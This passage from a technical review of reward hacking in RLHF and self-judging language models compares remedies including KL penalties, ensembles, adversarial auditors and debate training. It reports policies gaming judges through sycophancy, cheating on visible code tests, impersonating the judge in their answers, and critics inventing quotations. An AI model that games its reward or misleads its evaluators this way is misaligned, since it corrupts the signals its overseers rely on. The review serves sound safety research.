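| A separate reward model, weaker start | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |

With plain self-grading, only the first round helped. Without the length correction, the stronger model seemed to improve in every round, with its win rate rising from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers also became 85% longer. Yuan's win rates were not corrected for length, so their steady rise may also overstate the improvement.

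The consistency method did much better, and in the third round the weaker model was still gaining while the stronger one had almost stopped. Agreement between the judges explains only part of this improvement, because the method also used several grading prompts and a length penalty, which plain self-grading lacked. Without the consistency training, the weaker model would still have risen from 18.5% to 22.7% in the third round. None of the methods changed accuracy on grade-school mathematics much.

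These results, along with the vanishing gap that Song and colleagues observed, suggest that most self-judging models improve for only about two or three rounds. The 2026 work gives no reason to expect more, since Zhou's Qwen model gained no accuracy over five rounds. But the amount of training in a round varies. Yuan's first self-judged round used about 4,000 pairs, while Shafayat and colleagues updated the labels at every step and saw gains for hundreds of steps, over more than 200,000 answers.

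### Shared errors, self-preference and separate judges

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own answers over equally good ones from elsewhere. When all the candidates come from the judge itself, a uniform bonus for its own work cancels out of every comparison, but a preference for the answers it is most likely to write still affects the results and has the same effect as sharpening. The uniform bonus matters when developers mix in answers from other sources or keep every answer above a fixed score. In tests by Song and colleagues, the most common score models gave their own answers was 10 out of 10. With scores like these, a fixed threshold removes few answers and many pairs tie.

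Shared errors are harder to remove. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty because of a mistake in its training data, it will draw on the same data when asked to check the year. A separate judge may have learned the right year. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model whose answers it checked, which favours a larger separate judge. In the table above, a separate reward model also beat plain self-grading from the second round on. But a stronger judge does not guarantee better data. Llama 3 was worse at filtering Llama 2's summaries than Llama 2 itself.

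Zhou tested whether other judges also accepted wrong answers that a model had come to accept when judging its own work. The table gives the share of the Qwen policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3 model, 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

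Every judge got worse, including those from other families, so the policy had found more than a quirk of its own grading. Zhou calls this a shared blind spot, but most of the failure of the three-judge panel in the last row comes from each judge being lenient, and a smaller part from errors they share. If the three judges had made their errors independently, they would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training.

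Training against a separate judge reduced the problem but didn't solve it. With Llama as the judge, acceptance ended 40 percentage points above accuracy, compared with 74 for self-judging. Published error rates suggest that the Llama gap was already about 33 points before training, so it grew by roughly 7 points, compared with 23 for the self-judge. These figures come from test samples of different sizes, and the Llama runs varied by about 9 points. Rewarding only answers that all three judges accepted did worse. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted far more of them.

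The Qwen model could recognise most of its own errors when it had to write its own solution before grading. It then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, even with the candidate answer in view. In Zhou's experiments, forming a judgement independently of the answer mattered more than using a different model. Writing a solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. The same instruction made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse on programming tasks, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

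## Methods that limit exploitation of the judge

Every judge makes errors, so developers try to stop the policy from exploiting them. They can limit how far training moves the policy, score answers more cautiously, retrain the judge, or help the judge with each verdict.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty discourages every change to the policy, good or bad. Suppose a policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and a misleading one 1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the judge scores them 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective for several values of the penalty $\beta$.

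| Penalty $\beta$ | Good answer | Misleading answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 14% | 3% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 26% | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 84% | −0.70 |

With a weak penalty, the misleading answer dominates. The best penalty, a little below 1, raises the average to only 0.14. If the judge had correctly scored the misleading answer at −1, a penalty of 0.25 would have given an average of 0.85. The penalty here prevents a collapse but also prevents most of the available improvement.

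According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), developers can make the same calculation for a real policy before training it. They sample answers from the original policy, score them with both the judge and a gold measure, and reweight them by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. In the paper's tests, a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though more were needed when the penalty was weak. The estimate misses any exploit too rare to appear in the sample. It also describes the exact solution, and policies trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of that solution in the same experiments.

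In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models, and reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they used a single proxy judge and relied on the penalty alone, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline in gold reward, and this considerably lowered the final result. In the experiments with the deceived gold judge, none of the four penalties tried with a non-reasoning judge prevented the decline.

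### Early stopping

Developers can stop training when gold reward peaks instead of limiting how far the policy moves. The judge's score can't identify that peak because it keeps rising afterwards, and the training loss is no better as a guide. In tests reported in *EvalStop* (2026), a rule that stopped runs when the loss levelled off was right only about 52% of the time. A rule that stopped every run was right 57% of the time, because most of the runs were over-optimising.

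Finding the peak therefore requires frequent, trusted measurements. When *EvalStop* checked quality only after every 30% of a run, it detected the decline so late that it saved less than 1% of the run's time. Each check also needs many labels. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 73% to 71%, for example, developers need about 8,000 labels at each of the two checkpoints, or somewhat fewer if they use the same prompts both times. At a dollar per human label, one check could cost about $8,000.

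Another approach is to predict when exploitation will begin. *SimHack* (2026) does this with a simulator built on data from 325 training runs on coding problems. Using it to choose prompts and their order delayed exploitation by 96.6% and improved performance. Exploitation began sooner when the policy sampled more answers per prompt, and moving from easy to hard prompts made it worse. These policies weren't training against a learned judge, however, so the predictions may not carry over. (Measuring exposure before training, described earlier, has a similar purpose.)

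### Ensembles and cautious scores

An ensemble is a group of judges that score the same answer. If their scores differ, at least one is wrong, so developers can treat disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a proxy judge on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores.

Suppose four judges score answer X at 2.0 and a fifth wrongly scores it at 7.0. All five score the better answer, Y, at 2.8.

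| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.8 | X |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 2.8 | Y |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.0 | 2.8 | Y |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For $k$ judges with scores $r_i$, the cautious score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

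where $\beta$ is the KL penalty. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. With $\beta$ = 1, answer X gets 2.2. The formula therefore calls for more caution when the KL penalty is weaker.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no decline in gold reward with either cautious rule, but using the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single judge, ensembles raised final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single judge needed, eliminated the decline without noticeably reducing performance.

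Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times. The 25 judges of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but their scores for the policy's answers differed more as training went on. Scores differed less between judges that shared a pretrained model, which made those judges a worse ensemble. In best-of-n on summaries, the average win rate over the original policy was 85.3% with a single judge, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble pretrained separately.

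Even the separately pretrained judges shared some errors. After training against them, about half of a chat model's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the judges rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the judges favoured these changes, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. In the example above, if all five judges scored X at 7.0, every rule would choose it.

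The source of the labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, and any errors they added were random. Human preference data contains patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every judge can learn and exaggerate.

Paes and colleagues prove that averaging judges can't remove a bias they share. As the number of independently trained judges $n$ grows, the policy's gold reward approaches what it would be if the policy were trained on the average of all such judges, including any bias in that average. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of judges halves it.

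Ensembles take extra memory and computing. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes estimating uncertainty from a single judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes lowering the reward when the judge's internal representation of an answer is unusual compared with its representations of the starting policy's answers. This might catch errors that a whole ensemble shares, because it detects unfamiliar answers rather than disagreement between judges, but it could also penalise good answers for being new.

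Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a single judge to give cautious scores. At each step, the current judge selects the best of $n$ answers to each prompt. Training then lowers the scores of those answers relative to reference answers, while a second term keeps the judge accurate on its labelled pairs. An answer tends to keep a high score only if the labelled pairs support it. On Reddit summaries, the method raised the best-of-n win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%, and PPO worked well without a KL penalty. The method needs no new labels, but if the existing ones favour long answers, the judge will keep that bias.

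### Retraining the judge

Developers can also retrain the judge on correctly labelled examples of answers it overrated. These answers can come from the current policy or from a separate policy trained to find exploits.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared retraining with several other remedies. They trained an attacker policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model. They then used its answers to retrain the reward model and, separately, to train an auditor, a small classifier that estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good from the reward model's internal activations. The attacker also earned rewards for evading the auditor, so the two trained against each other.

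During the policy's own training, the auditor then reduces suspicious rewards:

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is. With $\gamma$ = 1, an answer that scores 5 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.5. The formula works as a penalty only if scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it. Reward models trained on preference pairs have no natural zero, so developers would need to check this.

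The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy is measured by how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Cheating on code means writing programs that exploit visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
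| PPO, no remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Judge retrained on ensemble disagreements | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained on attacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the attacker's answers removed 73% of the sycophancy that PPO had added, but only 46% of the cheating. It also lowered helpfulness by almost nine points. The auditor did better on every measure, and results were similar for the other two models in the study. But the researchers were testing their own method, and the table has only one result for the KL penalty, which might do better or worse at another strength. The auditor also relies on trusted labels, since the researchers checked its examples of good answers against gold measures for each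 task.

Training a judge against known exploits may do little to protect it from others. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs with one good answer and one flawed answer, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For each model, they chose three or four kinds that it handled badly, then compared fine-tuning on examples of these with editing the model directly. The table shows the share of pairs in which the models preferred the good answer, averaged across all eight.

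| Reward model | Chosen flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 70% | 82% |
| Edited | 86% | 81% |

A scalar reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, and the edit changes those weights. It takes the pairs that the model got wrong, averages the difference in features between the flawed and good answers in each pair, and removes the resulting direction from the weights. The edit needs at most about 80 example pairs and no training, but it doesn't apply directly to a language model that writes out its verdict.

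Neither method improved results on the other flaws by more than about two points, so a policy can move on to whatever exploits remain, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern. The results for edited and fine-tuned models also come from fixed pairs. Huang and colleagues' verifier improved on a fixed test and then became easier to exploit, so only a training run can show whether a correction holds.

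### Debate training

In debate training, a critic argues against each answer before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of this method on competition-style mathematics. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy, but not to set rewards in the debate runs.

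1. The generator writes a solution, after reasoning that the critic and the judge can't see.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, then writes a critique. It loses reward if it exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
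5. Training updates a single model, which plays both roles under different prompts.

After training, developers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate. It can learn to point out the mistake when the generator finds a new way to mislead the judge, which is fixed and can't adapt.

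The table gives the highest accuracy on validation problems.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the answer key, or 45%. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate as training continued, whereas with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising. Developers without an answer key would therefore lose much less by training for too long if they used debate.

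The judge's verdicts also remained reliable for much longer with debate. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the answer key. When the judge worked alone, the coefficient fell steadily. The generator had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Generators trained with debate didn't develop these habits, though they still took mathematical shortcuts.

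These results come from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The 45% is also uncertain because it depends on the single run with the answer key.

Kenton and colleagues also tried changes other than debate. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the policy exploited it faster. Asking the generator for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy decline faster. In preliminary tests, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who used best-of-n instead of training and found that optimising the critic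 added little.

### A weaker judge and a dishonest critic

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The generator exploited this judge sooner, and a single critique protected it much less than it had protected the normal judge. Letting the generator reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with one critique. The reply had not helped the normal judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

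In early experiments without word limits, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing long critiques. It won almost every debate, which caused accuracy to collapse. If the judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong solutions receive the same reward, and the Youden index falls to about zero. Word limits prevented this exploitation, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

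Even with limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Instructing the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because attacking them brought it more reward.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. That generator also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the policy could already solve. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens.

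The two findings are compatible because a generator can improve while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. But that gap in acceptance rates may shrink as the critic improves, and its disappearance led to the collapse seen without word limits.

A critic can help only if it knows something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate without training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The second condition may be harder to meet. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the answer key, it learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge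 of the truth.

Debate in this form is untested on tasks without a clear right answer, which are the ones that most need a judge. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used reading comprehension questions, which also had known answers. On questions of taste or values, the critic may have no decisive mistake to point out, and persuasive style could matter more.

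### What each method needs

The methods differ most in whether they need trusted labels, from people or an answer key, and in how much extra computing they require. The table's second column refers to labels needed beyond those used to build the original judge.

| Method | Extra trusted labels | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None to run it | Little | Blocks good changes too |
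| Early stopping | Many, at every check | Little | Misses the peak if checks are rare |
| Ensemble | None | Several judges per answer, more with separate pretraining | Shared errors |
| Pessimistic judge | None | Best-of-n sampling while training the judge | Keeps biases in the labels |
| Retrained judge | Labels on overrated answers | Finding exploits and retraining | New exploits |
| Auditor | Some, to check good examples | Training an attacker and an auditor | Exploits unlike the attacker's |
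| Debate | None to set rewards | A critic, and more training steps | The critic misleads the judge |

Debate needs more training partly because only half of each batch trains the generator's solutions. Kenton and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so accuracy took longer to peak. An ensemble needs more compute for scoring but leaves the training procedure unchanged, and it works well with a small KL penalty.

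Methods that need no trusted labels to run may still need them for tuning. Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty for each method by its final gold reward. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, so they could see that accuracy collapsed without word limits. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model in place of an answer key on tasks that have none. That model would also have to resist persuasion by the policy, which gpt-oss-120b failed to do when it served as the gold judge for general requests.
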